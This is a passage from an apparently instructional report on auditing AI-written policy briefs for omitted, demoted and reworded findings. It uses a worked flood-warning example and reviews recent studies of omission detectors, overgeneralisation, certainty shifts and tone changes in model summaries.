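The middle column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers gave the models nearly the same rating instructions as the experts received. The models' answers varied considerably from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.45. They also correlated poorly with the same models' summaries, at 0.33 on average and 0.56 at best. The mismatch was especially clear for limitations in astrophysics, which the models rated as fairly important but almost never included in their summaries.

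### How much the experts disagreed

The models' correlation of 0.24 is low, but the experts also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely anyone could match them as a group. The results look considerably different when broken down by type of text. This breakdown covers six of the models (four for the meetings) and a baseline that filled its summaries with random content.

| Type of text | Experts with one another | Models' summaries with experts | Random content with experts |
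|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

On meetings, the material most like a hearing, the models agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other. They roughly matched that level on linguistics papers, exceeded it on astrophysics papers, and fell clearly short of it only on clinical trials. On clinical trials and linguistics papers, random content matched the experts' ratings about as well as the models did, which suggests that the measure is not very sensitive.

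The study used only three physicians, five raters for each of the other fields, and at most 21 questions. Trienes and colleagues also warn against treating the ratings as a gold standard, because people may write summaries differently from how they rate questions. The experts rated types of information in general, whereas an official who weights F8 is judging one fact for one decision. That is probably easier to agree on, though the study did not test this. The study is therefore better evidence that importance is a matter of judgement than that models judge it badly.

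The models are also old, from 2024 or earlier. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, on 120 web pages, each highlighted by at least 12 people. The models ranked each page's sentences by importance, and the top 20 per cent counted as kept. Because readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar position and length. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 per cent of the popular sentences and 19.9 per cent of the others. On the 92 pages that allowed a comparison, it predicted the crowd's choices about as well as a single human reader did, and Claude Opus 5 scored somewhat higher.

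Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work at the highlighting company Glasp, note that their result appears to contradict the weak correlation in the earlier study, but leave the conflict unresolved. The difference might come from comparing highlights with expert ratings, from asking for a ranking instead of a summary, or from allowing for position and length. The models' results also depended on the wording of the instruction. Their advantage over chance was about twice as large when they ranked sentences by importance as when they predicted what a typical reader would highlight.

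It also shrank by more than half when GPT-5.4 could keep only 5 per cent of the sentences, partly because so few fit. A 500-word brief on an 11,300-word report has about the same limit. In any case, highlights record what ordinary readers chose to keep from pages they had picked themselves, and a minister who has to make a decision has different needs.

Picking out notable sentences is only part of writing a good summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts included very long documents and European Union legislation. Raters ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, although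 those by GPT-5.4 and Claude read more coherently. Newer models may identify what a typical reader finds notable but still convey less of it than a skilled writer would.

### Who should make the list

The reader, or someone who knows the reader's decision well, has to set the weights. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a model do this instead. Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, put questions from their own work to a system and chose between competing summaries of the relevant papers. For each person, a model then listed what someone with that role and question would need to know, and scored each summary on how much of the list it covered. This is close to an automatic finding list, but the scores failed to predict which summaries the readers chose. Agreement was −0.15 with one model as judge and −0.09 with another, where 0 is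 chance.

Both judges were fairly small open models, and a current one might do better. However, Cachola and colleagues trace the failure to the score's two assumptions, that the model guesses the reader's needs correctly and that every need is equally important. A stronger model would not remove either assumption. Telling the *writing* model about the reader did help somewhat. With the better of the two writing models, readers preferred the tailored summary to the generic one roughly 65 per cent of the time, though with a wide margin of error. So it makes sense to put the minister's role and decision into the prompt, but a person should still set the weights in the audit.

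A minister will not weight forty findings, but a private secretary or adviser can do it after asking the minister one question, such as what would make them refuse to extend the scheme. If the stakes are high, two people should set the weights separately and compare them before either opens the brief. They may well disagree about F5, which could merit a 3 because people who have had several false alarms might ignore the next warning. They can record both weights without settling the disagreement, then check whether the choice changes the audit's result.

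Asking the model whether it left out anything important is not a reliable substitute for listing what the summary should contain, because a model's ratings of importance are a poor guide to what its own summary includes. It can rate limitations as important and still leave them out. However, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, compared with only 0.25 for its summaries, so a model's list of priorities may be a useful first draft of what a brief should contain.

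A second model is not an independent check either, so if two models both leave out the backup power, that is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. For *What Matters to an LLM?* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues had seven models summarise news articles and chat conversations at ten lengths, and recorded which words kept reappearing. The models' choices were broadly similar and quite unlike those of older summarising methods. Models from the same developer resembled each other most, especially on news, which would favour using a different company's model for the second opinion. But Trienes and colleagues did not find that models from the same developer were consistently more alike, so changing companies may not help much.

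Models can still do much of the clerical work, provided they go through the source piece by piece. In the lawsuit study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better summaries than the other 11 models, but they contained only 55.3 per cent of the checklist information in the experts' summaries, even though the prompt had defined all 26 items. The models did worst on rare items such as settlements, which usually come near the end of the documents. When models worked through the documents in chunks and looked for one item at a time, they found 28 percentage points more of the information than the top five models' summaries contained on average. This method also produced more errors, because a wrong entry from an early chunk tended to stay on the list.

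An official can therefore have a model propose findings chapter by chapter, each with a page reference. The official then checks every entry against its page, strikes out the wrong ones and sets the weights. Missing findings are harder to spot than mistakes. To look for them, the official should read a few randomly chosen pages without looking at the draft, note the findings on them, and compare these with the draft. If the draft lacks a finding of weight 3, the official should read the whole source.

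## Finding what was left out or moved down

Once the finding list is complete and weighted, the auditor can open the brief. They first check which findings it contains, and then in what order.

### Marking each finding

The auditor works down the list and looks in the brief for words that express each finding. If the brief has any, the auditor copies them next to the line and marks the finding present or partly present; if it has none, the finding is marked absent. The auditor works from the list because someone who works down the brief, ticking off findings as they come up, never has to look for the missing ones.

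A finding is present if someone who read only the brief would learn it, including any figure on the list. It is partly present if an important piece is missing. For example, a brief on the flood-warning scheme might say that "coverage was lower in some areas". The minister would learn that there is a gap (F2), but not that it is in the two poorest districts or that warnings reached only 58 per cent of households there. A finding is also partly present if the brief only hints at it, for instance by recommending "further tests of backup power" without mentioning that nobody has tested it at 9 of the 30 stations.

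People disagree most about hints of this kind. In *OmitEHR*, a study of hospital summaries (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged whether a summary stated, indirectly reflected or left out each of 300 sentences from patients' notes. They agreed on 81 per cent of the sentences, and 33 of their 57 disagreements were about whether a sentence was indirectly reflected or left out. An auditor who marks a finding as partly present should therefore write down what is missing, so a colleague can check the decision.

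Each line on the list has to be a finding, because a summary can mention every topic and still leave out the findings. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI-written situation reports on five disasters with those of humanitarian organisations. Four models scored each report on 15 topics, such as casualties, funding and access, with 1 for present, 0.5 for partial and 0 for absent. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one model gave the best group of AI reports an average of 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, while the other three scored the human reports higher. Yet across the three main disasters, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day.

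The study shows that a report can do well on a topic checklist with hardly any of the official figures in it. It doesn't show that models drop figures when they summarise, because the AI reports were based on social media posts, which lacked most of those figures. A checklist with a line for "reach of the warnings" would give the flood-warning brief full credit for F1 alone, and the score wouldn't show that the poorest districts were missing.

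### Scoring the flood-warning brief

Suppose the model's brief reports F1, F3, F7, F4 and F2, in that order. The auditor's sheet looks like this:

| | Finding | Weight | In the brief? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Warnings reached 91 per cent of households | 2 | Present | 1st |
| F2 | Only 58 per cent in the two poorest districts | 3 | Present | 5th |
| F3 | Lead time rose from 4 to 7 hours | 2 | Present | 2nd |
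| F4 | Cost 12 per cent over budget | 2 | Present | 4th |
| F5 | False alarms doubled | 2 | Absent | |
| F6 | Lead-time figure rests on three floods | 3 | Absent | |
| F7 | Staff completed their training | 1 | Present | 3rd |
| F8 | Backup power untested at 9 of 30 stations | 3 | Absent | |

A check for invented content finds nothing wrong, because everything in the brief is also in the audit report. Coverage is five out of eight, or 63 per cent. Weighted coverage takes account of importance:

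$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of finding $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the finding is present, 0.5 if it is partly present and 0 if it is absent. The five reported findings have a total weight of 10 and the whole list has 18, so weighted coverage is 56 per cent. This is lower than plain coverage because the missing findings are more important, on average, than the ones in the brief. If the brief had reported only that coverage was lower in some areas, F2 would count for 1.5 instead of 3, and the score would fall to 47 per cent.

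The list of what is missing matters more than the percentages. The brief includes only one of the three findings of weight 3. The minister would not learn that the backup power is untested, and would read that lead time rose by three hours without learning that this figure is based on three floods.

On a longer list, a serious omission hardly changes the percentage. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and had software check each note against about 38 facts from the transcript. Coverage averaged 95.3 per cent for complete notes and 92.9 per cent for notes with a fact removed. When the software flagged notes below a coverage cut-off, it caught 7.6 per cent of those with an omission. When it flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, it caught 20.6 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms.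 An auditor should therefore report every missing finding of weight 3 by name, however high the overall coverage is.

### Checking the order

To check for demotion, the auditor looks at which finding comes first in every pair of reported findings with different weights. Five findings make ten pairs, but the three pairs among F1, F3 and F4 don't count because those findings all have a weight of 2. Of the other seven pairs, two are in the right order, because F1 and F3 both come before F7 (staff training). The remaining five are inverted, because F2 comes after all four of the others and F4 comes after F7.

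$$\text{share of inverted pairs} = \frac{\text{pairs with the lower-weight finding first}}{\text{all pairs with unequal weights}} = \frac{5}{7}$$

With so few findings, a bad order can easily be an accident. There are 20 ways to arrange these five weights, and 6 of them have five or more inverted pairs. One brief is therefore weak evidence that a tool tends to bury important findings. A share well above half across many briefs would be much stronger evidence. The cause makes no difference to this minister, because the most important finding in the brief still comes last.

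Some inversions are harmless. If a brief opens with "Warnings reached 91 per cent of households, but only 58 per cent in the two poorest districts", F1 comes before the more important F2, but no reader would miss F2. The auditor should also check how much space each finding gets. If the brief has forty words on staff training and eight on the poorest districts, it has demoted F2 even if F2 comes first.

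### The objection that every summary omits something

A short brief can't include everything, so a missing finding is not automatically a fault. The auditor has to show that something less important was included instead. The simplest way to do this is to try to write a better brief of the same length.

The five findings in the brief take 41 words as worded in the original finding list. An auditor could use the same 41 words to report F2, F3, F6 and F8 instead, including a few words added to F2 so that it makes sense alone ("In the two poorest districts warnings reached only 58 per cent of households"). This version gives the lead-time figure with its caveat and includes all three findings of weight 3, so the word limit cannot explain why the model's brief lacks them.

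This better brief would score lower on plain coverage because it has four findings instead of five. Its weighted coverage rises only from 10 to 11 out of 18, because the new version drops the overspend, the training and the overall reach of the warnings to make room. A finance official who had given the overspend a weight of 3 might reasonably prefer the original, so the result of the test depends on the weights.

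Sometimes no exchange would help because the word limit is too low. A 25-word brief could hold only F2 and F8, so it would have to leave out lead time and the caveat. Whoever set the limit can then decide whether the missing findings are worth another sentence or two.

A different model can sometimes fit more information into a brief without making it longer. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o conveyed more information than Llama 3.1 in summaries of similar length.

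### Having a model do the marking

Fox and colleagues found that it hardly works to give a model the source and the brief and ask whether anything is missing, though this would be less tedious than marking forty findings by hand. They gave a judging model pairs of notes that were identical except for one fault, and measured how often it scored the faulty note lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the instructions, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They think the open question gives the model nothing specific to check.

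The software performed better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then asked, for each fact, whether the note contained it. On a set of notes held back for testing, this approach scored 0.79 on omissions. Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. When the model had a list of facts in its instructions but still gave one overall score, it scored only 0.63, compared with 0.57 without the list. An official who wants help with the marking should therefore ask the model about one finding at a time and have it quote the words in the brief that express that finding.

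Even so, the method that caught the most omissions found only 36.9 per cent of the notes that had one, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete notes. It did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note, catching 4 of 57 such cases. The brief that recommends testing the backup power without saying why would pose a similar problem. The software also wrote its own list of facts, so these results don't show how well a model would do with a list written by a person.

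People reading without a list aren't reliable at finding omissions either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, about the same as their rate for factual errors.

### How automatic omission detectors work

An automatic detector has to determine whether a finding belongs in the summary and whether it is there. Software can check whether the finding is there by comparing texts. Determining whether it belongs is harder, and the main detectors differ most in how they approach this.

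*ARC* (Argument Representation Coverage; Elaraby and Litman, 2026) relies on experts' labels to identify the important arguments in a document. It uses 1,049 Canadian legal opinions, with the issues, reasons and conclusions labeled, and 40 articles on computer graphics, with the main claims and data labeled. GPT-4o splits each important argument into single facts, and a judging model classifies each fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or contradicted by it. An argument's score is its share of supported facts, and the summary's score is the average of the argument scores.

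The summary of one search warrant case mentioned that a justice of the peace had issued a warrant but omitted that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted robbery, so it scored 0.33 on the issue. It also scored 0.33 on the reasons and 1 on the conclusion, for an average of 0.56.

Elaraby and Litman tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download, and asked for summaries as long as the ones people had written. On the legal opinions, the best model scored about 0.73 and the human summaries 0.98. The human score is high largely by design, because the researchers took the important arguments from the human summaries, so the gap is weaker evidence that the models wasted space than it seems. The graphics articles allow a fairer comparison, because annotators had rated the importance of each sentence separately. There the best model scored 0.80 or 0.81,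 depending on the judge, and the human summaries 0.84 or 0.81. The gap between models and people may therefore be much smaller than the legal results suggest.

Depending on the model, summaries of the full set of legal opinions left out 28 to 47 per cent of the important facts and got only 3 to 6 per cent wrong. The models also kept conclusions better than the issues behind them, even when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length or position. If the same happens with audit reports, a brief will tend to keep the recommendations and lose some of the problems that led to them. Telling the models to focus on the key arguments did not reliably help. Of the four models given this instruction, two improved modestly on the legal opinions.

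Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR bases its standard of importance on what clinicians included in past summaries. It covers the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The researchers took 5,000 admissions from before clinicians commonly used language models and used GPT-5-mini to label which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes were reflected in the clinicians' own summaries. They then trained a small model to predict these choices for new patients.

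When a new AI-written summary arrives, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by importance and keeps the top $K$, a number the hospital sets. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of these, and the software flags the uncovered ones as possible omissions. A larger $K$ finds more possible omissions but costs more and gives reviewers more to read. With $K$ at 100, a check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

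Lin and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5-mini rated importance directly. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had produced which candidates, reviewed the top ten from each for 25 summaries:

| Possible omissions that clinicians confirmed, per summary | OmitEHR | Importance rated by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

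For 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. But both clinicians rejected 109 of the 250 candidate omissions it flagged, most often because the information wasn't important enough to include. The number of omissions OmitEHR missed is unknown because nobody read the complete records. The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced their judgments.

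EmbedKDECheck, a method by Oukelmoun and colleagues from the 2025 EMNLP conference on language technology, does not use a standard of importance. According to Lin and colleagues, it converts passages of the source and the summary into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then searches for parts of the source with little of the summary nearby. This takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a vital passage from a trivial one that the summary rightly leaves out. It might also fail to flag a missing F2, because the text about the poorest districts would lie close to the text about households in general.

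Karkehabadi and colleagues tested an English adaptation of this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary had lost a single detail. For example, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". The adaptation scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers made the adaptation themselves and were promoting a rival method, so the score does not establish how well the original works. But losses this small are common in briefs, and the result gives an office little reason to rely on the method to find them.

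Their own method, COVERAGE-TRACE, has a person choose the fact to check. The software changes that fact in the source, for example from 9 untested stations to 2, and measures how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a model gives the summary $S$, $X$ is the original source and $X'$ is the altered one. If the summary mentions the 9 stations, it should be less probable given the altered source, so $\Delta$ should be large; if it omits them, $\Delta$ should be small. On the same 80 pairs, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. But replacing words in the source with synonyms also changed the probabilities, and when the team allowed for this, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. For now, asking a model directly about each finding is simpler, and the auditor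 can check the answer against the quoted words.

### Using these methods on policy reports

None of these teams tested a detector on official reports, but their central result probably applies to them too. In the legal opinions, models omitted important facts much more often than they got them wrong. Lin and colleagues cite a similar pattern in medicine, where clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements in 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records. The evidence for policy briefs is thinner. *Sci2Pol* puts missing core content first among four weaknesses of AI-written briefs, based on examples that experts had reviewed, but those examples do not show how often core content is missing.

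The detectors' settings carry over less well. Fox and colleagues flagged any note the model scored below 10 out of 10, which gave few false alarms on their test notes. The same rule would have flagged about 44 per cent of the notes from commercial products in which a checking panel had found nothing wrong. An office that buys a detector should expect to adjust the settings using its own briefs, including some that a person has checked and found complete.

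OmitEHR's way of learning what is important would be hard to copy, because most offices don't have thousands of past summaries paired with their sources. A parliamentary library might have them, but its briefs were written for many different readers and decisions, whereas hospital summaries all have much the same purpose.

A model trained on past summaries also learns their omissions. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written consultation notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of those facts may have been sensible cuts, since a good note can be brief, but a model trained on such notes can't distinguish sensible cuts from oversights. If a department's briefs have never mentioned backup power, a detector trained on them will probably rank it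 as unimportant, and the department will be reassured when the detector doesn't flag its omission.

An auditor can judge a finding's importance without past summaries by testing whether it changes a decision. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, 2024) measures how much each omitted fact matters to a simulated diagnosis, and reports broad agreement with clinical experts. For a policy brief, the auditor could show a colleague the version without the finding, ask what they would decide, then add the finding and ask again. If the colleague would extend the flood-warning scheme but changes their mind after learning that the backup power is untested, F8's weight of 3 is justified. This takes too long for forty findings, but it is practical for the two or three whose weight is in dispute.

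An office should be wary of tools that score a brief by its similarity to a reference text. *Sci2Pol* found that two common similarity scores, ROUGE and BERTScore, did not capture the quality of policy briefs. In Kumar's study of disaster reports, ROUGE did not indicate how complete a report was, and reports with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete.

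## Checking whether findings were reworded

A finding can be ticked off on the finding list and still be worded misleadingly. Suppose the brief on the flood-warning scheme includes the sentence "The scheme gives residents seven hours' warning". According to the audit report, average lead time rose from 4 to 7 hours, based on three floods. A hurried auditor might mark F3 as present because the brief mentions the warning time and the number seven. But the minister would expect residents to have seven hours' warning before the next flood, which the audit office has not claimed.

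After marking which findings are present, the auditor compares their wording with the source. Most of the evidence on how models change wording comes from science, medicine and news. Researchers have looked separately at how broad a claim is, how certain it sounds and what tone it has.

### Findings that become broader

Overgeneralisation means that a conclusion in the summary is broader than the one in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Between them, the models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Some also summarised 100 full-length medical articles. Coders looked for three shifts:

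- From a quantified claim to a general one. A general statement such as "parental warmth is protective" gives no number, so a reader can take it to cover some children or all of them.
- From the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which sounds true of coffee drinkers in general.
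- From description to recommendation. One research team wrote that its results supported the Mediterranean diet for heart patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

The researchers counted a text as generalised if its conclusions contained at least one general, present-tense or recommending statement of this kind. Twenty of the 100 original medical abstracts met this criterion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts met it, first with a plain request and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

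| Model | Plain request | Accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Llama 3.3 did worst, producing up to 73 more generalised texts than the 20 among the originals. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced twice as many generalised texts as the originals and only just missed significance (p = 0.064). Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5, which produced one more generalised text than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as significantly worse than the abstracts (p = 0.047), although they had set a threshold of 0.025 for that analysis.

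The instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who cannot stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they present the comparison as an untested idea. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so the result does not show that every request for accuracy backfires.

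For the full-length articles they had a human comparison, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for clinicians, had published an expert's summary of each one. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Against the experts, the models had an odds ratio of 4.85:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{p_h/(1-p_h)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the models' summaries with a generalised conclusion and $p_h$ is the share of the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee call the result "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30 per cent of the human summaries had such a conclusion, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 per cent of the models' summaries did, a little more than double. The figure also pools very different models. GPT-4 Turbo had a ratio of about 2 in one set-up and DeepSeek about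 29, and the comparison included no Claude model.

The last result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next token. If the model gives token $i$ a score of $z_i$, the software picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, so the software always picks it. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. Many chat products don't let users change this setting, but an office that runs a model through its own software usually can.

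### Whether the broader claims were wrong

Peters and Chin-Yee coded only the change in wording and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Their examples vary widely in seriousness. In one, DeepSeek changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a finding that linked weight-loss surgery to fewer cancers among adults with obesity. Few readers would act differently because of that change. In another, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and dropped the dose, the duration and the comparison. Each summary counts as one overgeneralisation.

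Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, so almost any interpretation of them will look like an error. Researchers often go much further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to help them make sense of the results. This is a fair criticism of the headline numbers but a less persuasive defence of a machine-written brief, because a minister who reads "the scheme gives residents seven hours' warning" will assume that the auditors said it. An analyst who wants to interpret the finding can do so in a separate sentence, under their own name.

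The coding also has no category for turning an association into a cause, which is one of the most serious changes. An abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the causal wording could also lead a health minister to fund a lifestyle programme.

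In the four older models, the only ones with a breakdown, recommendations were a smaller problem than the other two shifts. Given a plain request, these models added a recommendation to between 3 and 6 of their 200 summaries and removed one from between 4 and 10. An auditor should therefore look for lost recommendations as well as invented ones.

### Certainty in newer models

The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on newer ones. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear, though Grawitch calls this only an anecdote.

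There is better evidence on a related question, whether newer models preserve how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. These are the results for three of the larger models when they rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper reports:

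| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 31% |

Asking for a newspaper report may encourage confident language, but the same judge found a change in only 24 per cent of human journalists' versions of the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and aims. Most models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 did the opposite on this task, so an auditor also has to check for weakened findings.

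Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, including summaries of 500 academic abstracts. Five smaller models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Summarising whole documents is closer to what happens in a brief, but the researchers had not checked their whole-document measure against human judgement in the same way.

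Their results on temperature conflict with those of Peters and Chin-Yee. At temperature 0, changes in certainty became 9 to 20 per cent more frequent, and most of the additional changes made the claim sound more certain. The two teams measured different things in different models, so both may be right. Either way, an office can't rely on a low temperature to keep the wording faithful.

Instructions reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them. On the newspaper task, Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. Averaged over the models, the share of findings that came out more certain or less certain than the original fell from 64 to 42 per cent. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common, and it is worth adding to a prompt.

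Changes can also accumulate over several rounds of rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Before a brief reaches the minister, an agency may summarise it, a department may rewrite it and a private secretary may cut it, so the auditor should compare the final text with the original report rather than the previous draft.

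### Specialists and ministers read general statements differently

An official who knows the subject may not notice that a sentence is too broad for readers unfamiliar with it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion had three versions, one written as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

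Psychologists rated the general statements 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The differences are modest, and the sentences were presented without any context. Still, a specialist who approves "the scheme gives residents seven hours' warning" may read it more cautiously than the minister will.

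Across all groups, the past tense lowered the ratings by 0.36 points, but the drop was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople. Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralising. Tense is therefore a rough guide to how misleading a sentence is, and changing "gives" back to "gave" would not be enough to repair the flood brief, which also needs to mention the three floods.

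Readers found hedged statements slightly less credible than general ones, and past-tense statements slightly more credible. When the researchers asked how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64 per cent of the people who gave an answer preferred "this study suggests", and only 6 per cent chose the general statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement in 26 of 50 runs. That fits with the way models summarise, though a model's stated preference may not predict what it will write.

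### Changes of tone

A summary can keep the scope and certainty of a finding and still make it sound better or worse. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured this with 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their score is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

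$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f_c^{(i)} \neq f_s^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $f_c$ is the source's label, $f_s$ is the summary's label, and the bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Model | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
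| Gemma 3 (27B) | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 45.9% | 27.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.86 per cent is the simple average of the eight results for the first four models, all small or old. During peer review, the team added two newer models, Gemma and Qwen, and both changed the tone of the interviews more often. The team did not test any of the leading models of 2026.

In the interviews, the first four models turned 8.9 to 13.1 per cent of texts from negative to neutral and 7.3 to 8.6 per cent from neutral to negative. Fewer than 1 per cent went from one extreme to the other. An AI summary is therefore more likely to soften a criticism in a brief than to reverse it, for example by calling cracks in a flood barrier "maintenance needs".

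A single label for a whole text is a crude measure. One peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the title under which the team had submitted the work, pointed out that many texts mix good and bad points. The measure also can't separate rewording from omission, because dropping a criticism will change a summary's label and softening it might too. It can also miss the most important change, since a report on 46 barriers finished on schedule may well count as positive overall whether or not it uses the word "cracks". An office could use such a score to compare tools over hundreds of briefs, but to find a reworded sentence, somebody has to check the summary against the original sentence by sentence.

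### Whether a model can do the comparison

Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, built a test that resembles this task. At RAND, an American research institute, they used both people and AI to write claims about published policy reports. AI systems then judged how truthful each claim was according to the report.

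The test uses six categories of truthfulness instead of true or false, to show how systems deal with unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. In the flood-warning case, "the scheme saved lives" would be an unsupported assertion, and "lead time rose from 4 to 9 hours" would be partly inaccurate. "About one household in eleven got no warning" would be an inference, since the report says only that 91 per cent were reached. If the agency and the residents disagreed about whether false alarms do harm, a claim that presented one side's view as settled would hide a conflict of opinion.

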